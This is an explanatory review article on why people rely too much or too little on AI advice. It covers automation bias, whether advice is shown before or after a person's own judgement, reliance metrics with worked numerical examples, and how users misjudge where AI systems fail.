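# Why people rely on AI advice too much or too little: wrong beliefs about the AI, and advice shown before the decision

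## AI advice and the ways people misuse it

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use it to read scans, lenders to judge credit risk, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People and machines can also work together in other ways. A hospital could let the two vote, and online platforms already let software remove obviously prohibited posts and pass only the doubtful ones to a moderator. But AI-assisted decision-making is by far the most popular arrangement, according to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026). It is meant to let the person and the machine catch each other's mistakes, but in practice people often accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

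In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read dog X-rays with an AI tool the company was considering for deployment. The screen listed 33 possible findings with the AI's estimate of how likely each one was, and a red triangle marked any estimate of 60% or higher. For every finding, the radiologists gave their own estimate of its likelihood, answered yes or no, and could ask for a colleague's opinion.

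Suppose the AI puts a triangle beside "fluid in the chest", meaning it predicts that fluid is present. If there is fluid and the radiologist answers no, that is underreliance, or rejecting AI advice that is right. If there is no fluid and the radiologist answers yes, that is overreliance, or accepting AI advice that is wrong. Reliance is what a person does with advice, whether following it or overriding it, and appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A finding without a triangle is also advice, because leaving it blank amounts to predicting that the finding is absent. Only 91 of 1,320 possible findings in the Mars images were present, so an accurate tool leaves most of the list blank.

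A panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists set the correct answer for each image. They labelled it independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them marked it. The experts agreed only weakly, partly because the experimenters had deliberately picked hard images. Some of the apparent overreliance in such a study is therefore a radiologist siding with the AI against a divided panel.

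Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust from reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They treat trust as an attitude, which people report, and reliance as behaviour, which an experimenter can observe. Either can occur without the other. A clinician may distrust a system and still have to use it, and a user may think highly of a system mainly because it agrees with them.

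The words "case by case" are an important part of the definition. A radiologist who copied every answer from a tool that is right nine times in ten would be right just as often, but would accept all of its errors. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why anyone would keep a human in such a process, law and ethics aside. A stronger reason to keep one is complementarity, where the person and AI together do better than either alone. That requires the person to override the AI in the right cases.

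Making people more suspicious of all AI advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a signal detection model, a standard tool in psychology, to measure separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice. It found that people were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong, and that overall they relied on the AI too little.

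### Cockpits and control rooms

Both failures appeared in aviation and process control well before anyone studied AI advice. Computers took over fuel planning, navigation and fault diagnosis in aircraft, and much of the monitoring in nuclear plants and intensive care units, so the human's job shifted towards watching. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined terms that are still used. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is switching off or ignoring automation that would have helped. These ideas apply directly to AI advice, except that the terms describe a person's dealings with a whole system, such as an autopilot or an alarm, while overreliance and underreliance usually concern single pieces of advice.

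Automation bias, a form of misuse, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work that drew heavily on aircraft cockpits. It covers errors of commission, where the user acts on a wrong suggestion (a radiologist accepts a false flag), and errors of omission, where the user misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm (a radiologist overlooks an unflagged tumour). In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced the power to idle, so what people say they would do is not a reliable guide to their behaviour.

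A related failure is automation complacency, in which people don't carefully monitor a system that has usually worked. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer of them noticed the conflict than when controllers handled the situation by hand. In disuse, users' trust drops after they first see the system fail, and recovers slowly.

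Explanations of automation bias involve both beliefs and effort. People tend to think that the machine's analysis is better than their own. They also prefer the easier option and make less effort when someone or something else shares the task. The information they can check the machine against also seems to matter. According to one 2007 estimate, an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70%, but other studies found that people could still benefit from worse aids if they had the raw information and could combine it with the machine's output.

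In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust and reliance, not simply more. Research on AI advice adopted the same goal, though AI advice differs from that of earlier automation. Fogliato and colleagues note that a machine-learned model's accuracy often varies between types of case and can decline over time. This makes its failures harder to learn than those of a faulty gauge. But a model can also provide a confidence level or an explanation with each recommendation. Steyvers and Kumar see this as a real difference from older decision aids, because it helps users judge the advice. Users also have to process this extra information, however, and more information does not always lead to better decisions.

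### The judge and the advisor

The field also grew out of research on how people take advice from other people. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the basic set-up for this research, the judge-advisor system, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor only gives an opinion. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that this filled a gap, because studies of group decisions mostly looked at equal partners and studies of individual decisions left out interaction. Neither helped much in understanding how a patient uses a doctor's advice or an investor uses a broker's.

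The judge usually forms an opinion, receives the advice, and then gives a final answer. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) review 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 and describe the typical laboratory version. Students or other laypeople answer a set of quantitative questions, see the opinion of an anonymous peer, and revise their estimates, all within minutes. They generally can't choose whether to receive the advice. Treffenstädt points out that in many experiments no advisor is present, and the advice is a computer-generated number or an answer from an earlier study. Researchers therefore had to change little to replace the advisor with an AI, and the judge-advisor system is now a standard design in AI research.

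The two research traditions led researchers to expect opposite mistakes. One of the most robust findings with human advisors is that judges discount advice and give their own opinion too much weight, possibly because they know their own reasons better than the advisor's or because they think too well of themselves. Research on automation bias focused on people who follow the machine too readily. The difference may come partly from procedure, since the judges had normally committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas a cockpit aid runs the whole time. Pilots facing an alarm and students guessing the distance between two cities also differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it is a reason to examine whether people see advice before or after they form their own answer.

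### Advice with the problem, or after a first answer

In a one-stage flow, the advice appears together with the problem. The radiologist opens the image, sees the dog's chest and the red triangles at the same time, and gives one set of answers. Nobody, including the radiologist, knows what those answers would have been without the tool.

In a two-stage flow, the radiologist first examines the image with the AI's percentages and triangles hidden and records provisional answers. Clicking a button then reveals the AI's output, and the radiologist can revise the answers before moving on. Experiments on everyday judgements follow the same order. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Next they read the AI's prediction with an explanation, and identified the features the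 AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read it carefully. They then made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

Several fields have named these flows independently, so the literature is hard to search. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared the two orders for advice in general in *Pushing away from representative advice* and coined their own terms. Radiology's terms appear in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of physicians working with a diagnostic AI, uses a slightly different pair. "AI-first" and "decision-first" also occur.

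| Source | One-stage flow | Two-stage flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | one-step | two-step |
| Steyvers and Kumar; Raees and Papangelis | concurrent | sequential |
| *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* | concurrent | serial |
| FDA | concurrent | second read |
| Rader and colleagues | dependent | independent-then-revise |

Steyvers and Kumar also describe showing advice only when the user requests it, or after a delay. Both give the user a chance to think first, but they don't necessarily record what the user thought.

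Experimenters like the two-stage flow because it records a person's first answer. They need that answer to tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or matched what they already thought. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-stage flow and 4 used a one-stage flow, with some using both. But the two-stage flow is also one of the main proposed remedies for overreliance, so a study that uses it to measure reliance may well alter that reliance. The study's results may not hold for the many systems that show their advice straight away.

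*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a remedy for harmful reliance among accountants who use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The software would hide the model's output until the accountant had recorded a conclusion, the key evidence considered, and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce such reliance or entrench a mistaken first estimate.

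### What the user believes and what the user can compare

A mental model is a user's beliefs about what an AI can do, how it works and where it fails. Steyvers and Kumar also include what the user expects to result from working with it. Mental models are simplified because people use them to make predictions without much effort, and a simple one can work well. The important part for reliance is the error boundary, which separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A doctor who knows which diseases and groups of patients a tool handles well can follow its advice there and be careful elsewhere. If the doctor knows only that the tool is "about 90% accurate", they can't tell which answers to doubt.

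Users' beliefs about the AI determine how much weight they give its advice, and the order of steps determines whether they have a judgement of their own to compare it with. Suppose the radiologist examines the dog's chest first, sees no fluid, and then finds that the tool has flagged some. The radiologist can look again, but settling the disagreement still requires some idea of how good the tool and the radiologist each are at spotting fluid. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, is meant to address that problem, but it doesn't address the order of steps. A radiologist who reads "85%" before looking at the image may know exactly how often such a figure is right and still form no independent judgement about this dog. Advocates of the two-stage flow want users to form that judgement first, so that they can accept or reject the advice for their own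 reasons. The risk is that people will defend an answer once they have committed to it.

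## How reliance is measured

Researchers measure reliance on AI advice in several ways, and the same behaviour can look careful or careless depending on the measure. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a user's final answers that match the AI's. If a radiologist's final answer matches the tool's on 90 of 100 findings, the agreement rate is 90%.

The switch rate is the number of times the user changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times the two first differed. It leaves out cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose answer the user followed in those cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this measure the switch fraction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in much the same way, as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when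 their own was different.

Numerical estimates need another measure, because people often move only part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice is the share of the distance they cover:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, sees the AI's estimate of 300 km, and settles on 230 km. They moved 30 km of the 100 km toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small revision can change it a lot. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way or from three who adopted the advice and seven who ignored it.

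Agreement rates and switch rates don't depend on whether the advice was right. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 reported agreement rates and 8 reported switch rates. The most common measure, reported in 16, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which doesn't show what the advice contributed.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that nearly half of the reviewed experiments use. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. An ideal user would score 1 on both.

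Suppose a user and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80, the user, working alone, is right on 70, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 56 (0.8 × 0.7 × 100), only the AI on 24, only the user on 14, and neither on 6. They give the same answer on 62 questions and different answers on 38.

Let *s* be the switch rate towards right advice, in the 24 cases where only the AI is right. Let *w* be the switch rate towards wrong advice, in the 14 cases where only the user is right. Relative AI reliance is then *s*, and relative self-reliance is 1 − *w*. If the user never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the number of right final answers is:

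56 + 24*s* + 14(1 − *w*)

| User | *s* | *w* | Right final answers | Final answers matching the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 0 | 70 | 62 |
| Always follows | 1 | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 1 | 0 | 94 | 86 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.3 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Compliant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 80.4 | 94.8 |

The cautious user is more accurate than they would be alone, but less accurate than if they had copied every AI answer. The compliant user is slightly more accurate than the AI, even though they give up their right answer in four out of five cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The compliant user makes about 11 errors they would not have made alone, compared with about 4 for the cautious user. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors from any others. Schemmer and colleagues argue that there is a major ethical difference between errors where AI advice leads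 someone to abandon a right answer and errors on cases the person could not have solved anyway.

### When the pair beats the AI

The pair does better than the AI alone if 56 + 24*s* + 14(1 − *w*) is greater than 80. Rearranging gives:

14(1 − *w*) > 24(1 − *s*)

The left side is the number of AI errors that the user corrects, and the right side is the number of right answers that the user rejects. Schemmer and colleagues give the same condition in general form. At *s* = 0.5, the user rejects 12 right answers, so they have to reject wrong advice in more than 12 of the 14 cases, and *w* must be below about 0.14. At *s* = 0.9, they reject only 2.4 right answers, so *w* only has to be below about 0.83. If *s* is below about 0.42, the pair can't beat the AI even if the user never accepts wrong advice. Underreliance does a lot of harm here because the AI is more accurate than the user.

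The result also depends on the user's and the AI's errors being independent. If the user's 70 right answers were all to questions the AI also got right, the user could not correct any of the AI's errors, and the pair could not get more than 80 right.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, state the condition for beating the AI without reference to the person's first answer: the person must override more wrong advice than right advice. This limits how often someone can override without doing worse than the AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in 100 cases, so someone who overrides it more than 20 times must have rejected more right advice than wrong, however skilled they are. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 60 overrides. There is no similar limit on following advice, since a person who accepts nearly all of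 it can still beat the AI with a few well-chosen overrides.

A person working with an AI can also outscore the AI alone by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the person picks 7 recommendations to follow at random, the pair outscores the AI 18% of the time. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person follows 95 at random, this happens 31% of the time. Outscoring the AI by a small margin is therefore weak evidence that the person spotted its mistakes.

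### What a one-stage flow hides

Without a first answer, the experimenter can't calculate a switch rate and has to work from agreement alone, which may be uptake or coincidence.

In the 100-case example, the user who ignores the AI still matches it on 56 of its 80 right answers and 6 of its 20 wrong ones. An experimenter who saw only the final answers would conclude that this person accepted 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, when they accepted none. The cautious user appears to accept 51% of the wrong advice, although they switch to it in only 30% of the cases where they initially disagreed. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers count overreliance in two ways. The older method counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the user had already made the same mistake. Two papers could therefore report overreliance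 of 51% and 30% for the same behaviour.

Having people answer both before and after they see the advice removes this ambiguity, but it may change their behaviour. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, participants who got no explanations followed the advice only 30% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that committing to an answer first may have contributed to this figure.

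In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a cognitive model to estimate how people would have answered without advice. They asked 60 online workers to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. The AI's advice was visible for blocks of 48 images and hidden for blocks of 16. The order was random, so each image appeared with advice for some people and without it for others. The model uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, then combines these estimates into the probability that a given person would have classified a given image correctly alone.

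Call that probability *p*, and let *a* be the probability that the person switches to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. If the advice is right, the person can reach the right answer alone, or get it wrong and then switch:

probability of a right final answer = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose *p* is 0.6, and people in this position give the right answer 80% of the time when they see right advice. Then 0.8 = 0.6 + 0.4*a*, so *a* is 0.5. They would have been right 60% of the time anyway, so taking the advice adds only 20 percentage points. A similar formula covers wrong advice.

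The model lets *a* vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence, and which of three AIs the person worked with. One AI was less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. *a* doesn't depend directly on whether the advice is right, so the model does not estimate *s* and *w* separately. It allows people to favour right advice only to the extent that these other cues indicate the advice is right.

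Tejeda and colleagues then gave the same task to 75 other people in a two-stage flow, which let the researchers observe switching directly. The patterns were similar to those the model had inferred. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they had the more accurate AI. Final accuracy with the three AIs was 57%, 62% and 68% in the one-stage flow and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-stage flow. The researchers found no evidence of a difference and concluded that the order of steps does not matter much to how people rely on AI.

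That conclusion may not extend far beyond this task. Most people are very good at recognising everyday objects and can usually tell when they are guessing. Participants also saw the right answer after every image, so they could learn how good their AI was. Doctors and lenders often wait months for such feedback, or never get it. With only 20 to 25 people per AI in each flow, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few points.

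The model also assumes that people form their own judgement before considering the advice, even when the photograph and the advice appear together. If the advice leads someone to look less carefully at the photograph, the model counts the effect as switching. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much the AI influenced the answers, but not whether people had a judgement of their own to compare with the advice.

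### Following more or discriminating better

A user who can't tell right advice from wrong will switch to both at the same rate. In the 100-case example, if that rate is *r*, the user gets 70 + 10*r* answers right. The number of right answers rises from 70 to 80 as *r* goes from 0 to 1, although the user hasn't become better at judging the advice. Any interface change that makes people more often follow an AI that is more accurate than they are will tend to raise their accuracy in this way, even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

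In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw each listing and the AI's advice together and gave one answer. The AI, GPT-5.1, was right on 75% of the listings, as judged by three car experts. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. Of the other two groups, one got the separate verdicts and the other got an explanation.

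The researchers report that "appropriate reliance" rose from 61.8% in the plainest version to 66.9% in the richest. By this they mean the share of correct final decisions, so the figure is simply accuracy. Broken down by whether the AI was right, the results look different:

| | Plainest version | Richest version |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
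| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People followed both right and wrong advice more often, and the gap between the two rates hardly changed. Accuracy rose because there was three times as much right advice as wrong. The same shift could have lowered accuracy if the AI had been less accurate than its users. Over the whole experiment, people overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, so every group did worse than the AI alone. The increase in following wrong advice across the four groups was small enough to be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that people got no better at telling right advice from wrong than that they got worse at it.

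The extra verdicts changed behaviour only when the verdict from the photographs agreed with the one from the specifications. People took this agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its two verdicts agreed than when they conflicted.

If people got better at telling right advice from wrong, they would follow more of the right advice without following more of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues saw something like this when they highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict on each hotel review. Relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 72% and 69%. But the evidence for the rise was borderline, and about 100 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest fall in self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*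 (2024) found a less favourable pattern for explanations that include examples. These led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

Guo and colleagues measure the two problems on the same scale. They calculate the best score a person could have reached by following the AI as often as that person did. The reliance loss is how far this score falls below the best possible score, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is how far the person's actual score falls below the calculated score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

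The cautious user in the example switches in 16.2 of the 38 disagreements. If all those switches had been to correct advice, the score would have been 86.2. The 7.8 points between that and the perfect 94 are reliance loss, and the user loses another 8.4 points to discrimination loss. For the compliant user, reliance loss is 8.8 and discrimination loss is 4.8. The compliant user's discrimination loss is smaller even though *s* and *w* are closer together, because someone who follows almost all the advice has few choices left to get wrong.

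Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a general warning to be more sceptical would not fix.

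Two re-analyses suggest that the order of steps may also affect the two losses differently. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and accuracy was similar in both flows. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found a lower reliance loss in the two-stage flow but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the image data of Tejeda and colleagues. People followed the AI less in the two-stage flow, which brought the share of advice they followed closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but their final accuracy was slightly lower. The differences in the image data are small, and Schoeffer and colleagues designed their method mainly for yes-or-no decisions, while the image task had 16 categories. Still, people may use the advice differently in the two flows even when their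 accuracy is similar.

Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of cases of a certain kind and the user on 60%. Following the AI is sensible, but under the usual definition it is overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues would instead compare the user with a rational person who has the same information. By that standard, the perfect score of 94 may be an unfair target. Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern, so even a very good user may score well below 94. Case-by-case rates are still useful for counting harmful decisions, but a high rate of overreliance doesn't prove that the user was careless.

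### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust an AI is easier than recording what they do with its advice. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 included ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." People with higher scores took up more correct advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers. The ratings were therefore related to how readily people followed the AI, but not to how well they chose when to follow it. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance by nine points, but average trust stayed at about 4.4.

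Self-reports are an imprecise measure of how often people follow advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they agreed with its advice, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

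Schoeffer and colleagues note that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice. Trust also concerns the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on individual cases. In the 100-case example, the compliant user and the user with perfect discrimination both end up agreeing with the AI more than 85% of the time. Both might reasonably say they trust it a great deal, but the compliant user gets 80.4 answers right and the other gets 94.

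## What users get wrong about an AI's abilities

Users start to form an idea of where an AI fails before they see any of its advice. That idea then changes with what they hear about the AI's accuracy, with the AI's first successes and failures, and with feedback on later decisions, any of which can mislead them.

### How a mental model forms

People have beliefs about what AI is good at before they use it. Steyvers and Kumar report that, in hypothetical scenarios, people prefer human judgement when the stakes are high and prefer AI when the task seems to be about measurable facts. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants generally expected AI to do better than other people in a range of trivia categories.

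Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, measured how such opinions affect reliance. They recruited over 1,100 crowdworkers for a series of experiments. In the four main ones, participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, or sarcasm in a Reddit post, or used census details to judge whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They marked an answer on a slider, saw advice, and could then change their answer. The advice carried a computer icon for some participants and a person icon for others, and the researchers told everyone that its source was 80% accurate. Both groups got the same advice, which came from the average answers of about 50 people. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought an AI or the average person would do better at the task.

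| Task | Source that most participants thought better | Accuracy gain, "human" advice | Accuracy gain, "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI (67%) | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Cities | AI (62%) | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Sarcasm | Human (80%) | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Income | AI (66%) | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

In all four tasks, people changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as coming from the source most of them thought was better. When they did change an answer, the label made little difference to how much they changed it. Their beliefs about humans and AI therefore mainly affected whether they used the advice at all. Dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion behaved similarly.

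The advice was identical, so people who ignored it more often under one label were responding to something irrelevant. With a real AI, a belief about its abilities could well be correct, since some AIs are bad at spotting sarcasm. But knowing how well an AI does a task overall doesn't help anyone decide which of 32 Reddit posts it has misread.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested what happens when people are given the wrong accuracy figure for an AI. They asked 94 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, as border officers do. The participants worked through four blocks of 48 pairs, one of them without AI. The researchers described the AI as 95% accurate in one of the other blocks, described it as 70% accurate in another, and said nothing about its accuracy in the third. The same AI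 made all the predictions, and it was right about 93% of the time.

Participants tended to accept more wrong predictions when they believed the AI was 95% accurate, and to reject more right ones when they believed it was 70% accurate. The analysis found that the stated accuracy affected responses to right and wrong predictions differently, but no difference between any two of the stated figures was statistically significant. Each block also contained only three or four wrong predictions, which is very few for measuring overreliance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a follow-up by the same group (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), describes people as adjusting their reliance to the accuracy they had been led to expect, which is a firmer claim than the original data support.

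First experiences with an AI can make people rely on it more or less. In a 2018 face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, participants received feedback on their answers, and in one round all the AI's predictions were right. After that round, participants followed the AI more, and they made more errors when it began to give wrong predictions. In a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who watched an algorithm make some mistakes then preferred to rely on human judgement, although the algorithm was more accurate on average. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Steyvers and Kumar point out that participants in such experiments chose between human and algorithm only once and didn't learn how their choice turned out. Although they had seen the algorithm's mistakes, they hadn't seen how often they themselves would have made mistakes on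 the same problems.

People judge an AI's abilities better when they make many decisions and see the results. Without feedback, they can still get a rough idea of its overall quality by checking its answers to questions where they feel sure of their own, provided they are right to feel sure. But they need advice least on these questions, and an AI that gets them right may still fail on harder ones.

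### Expecting the AI to find hard what people find hard

Users often fill the gaps in their knowledge of an AI with what they know about people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and describe it with a simple model. It has two parts. First, people assume that anyone who attempts problems in a subject has a single level of ability in it, so that a more able person does better on every problem. Second, they judge how difficult a problem is for the AI partly by how difficult it is for humans:

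perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI

If *λ* is 0, the user knows exactly which problems the AI finds hard. If *λ* is 1, the user assumes that the AI finds the same problems hard as people do.

The two parts together determine what a user learns from a mistake. Nearly everyone can solve an easy problem, so failing one is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Solving a hard problem is likewise stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. These rules are sensible for judging a student, but they mislead users when the problems that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people.

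Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to people and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, so a problem's difficulty for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on particular problems, and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. Both groups lowered their predictions as the problems became harder for humans. The predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply, so people didn't treat it entirely as a person, but accurate predictions would hardly have fallen at all. Participants next saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem and could revise their predictions. As the model implies, a failure lowered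 their expectations more if the problem was easy for humans, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

A field experiment found a similar reaction to strange mistakes. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData, sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real errors of one kind or the other, choosing pairs that other parents had rated equally useless.

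Parents' estimate of Dewey's performance dropped 80% more after they saw the stranger errors than after they saw the more understandable ones. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable errors. Only 1.3% (about 6 people) and 3.3% (about 15 people) went on to use Dewey, so the effect on stated choices is much better established than the effect on actual use. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who were put off by a strange error underestimated it.

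Calling this simply a bias would be unfair, because even experts find it hard to predict what a language model will get right, and someone with little experience of one has to start from some assumption. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute projection partly to limited information. People also project human choices onto AI, as well as human notions of difficulty. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

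### Guessing from one question to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Survey participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles.

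For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect what they expected on arithmetic. When two questions seemed related, people did generalise, and more readily from wrong answers than from right ones. These habits were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict them fairly well from the text of the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux see these findings as consistent with their own account, because people may believe that one ability covers mathematics and physics and another covers literature.

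Users can misjudge an AI when its abilities don't follow these groupings. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier. A user who tries the first model may conclude that it is good only for arithmetic, use it only for that, and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided equally among them, a third of its answers will be wrong. The second user therefore gets more wrong answers, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

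Real models were similarly uneven. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, but got a nearly identical problem wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it went on to fail.

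To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations would match each model's results. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the probability that a person gives it of being right. The score for each question, before the researchers rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1, is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The number *α* sets how much a wrong answer matters. At *α* = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, and someone who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. At *α* = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

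Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give users false confidence when mistakes matter a lot. The difference between the two models is too small to be strong evidence for this, since it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The low scores of all eight models are more informative, because they show that one example taught people very little about where any of the models would fail. At *α* = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. A score of about 0.38 means that they would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

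### One level of trust for every case

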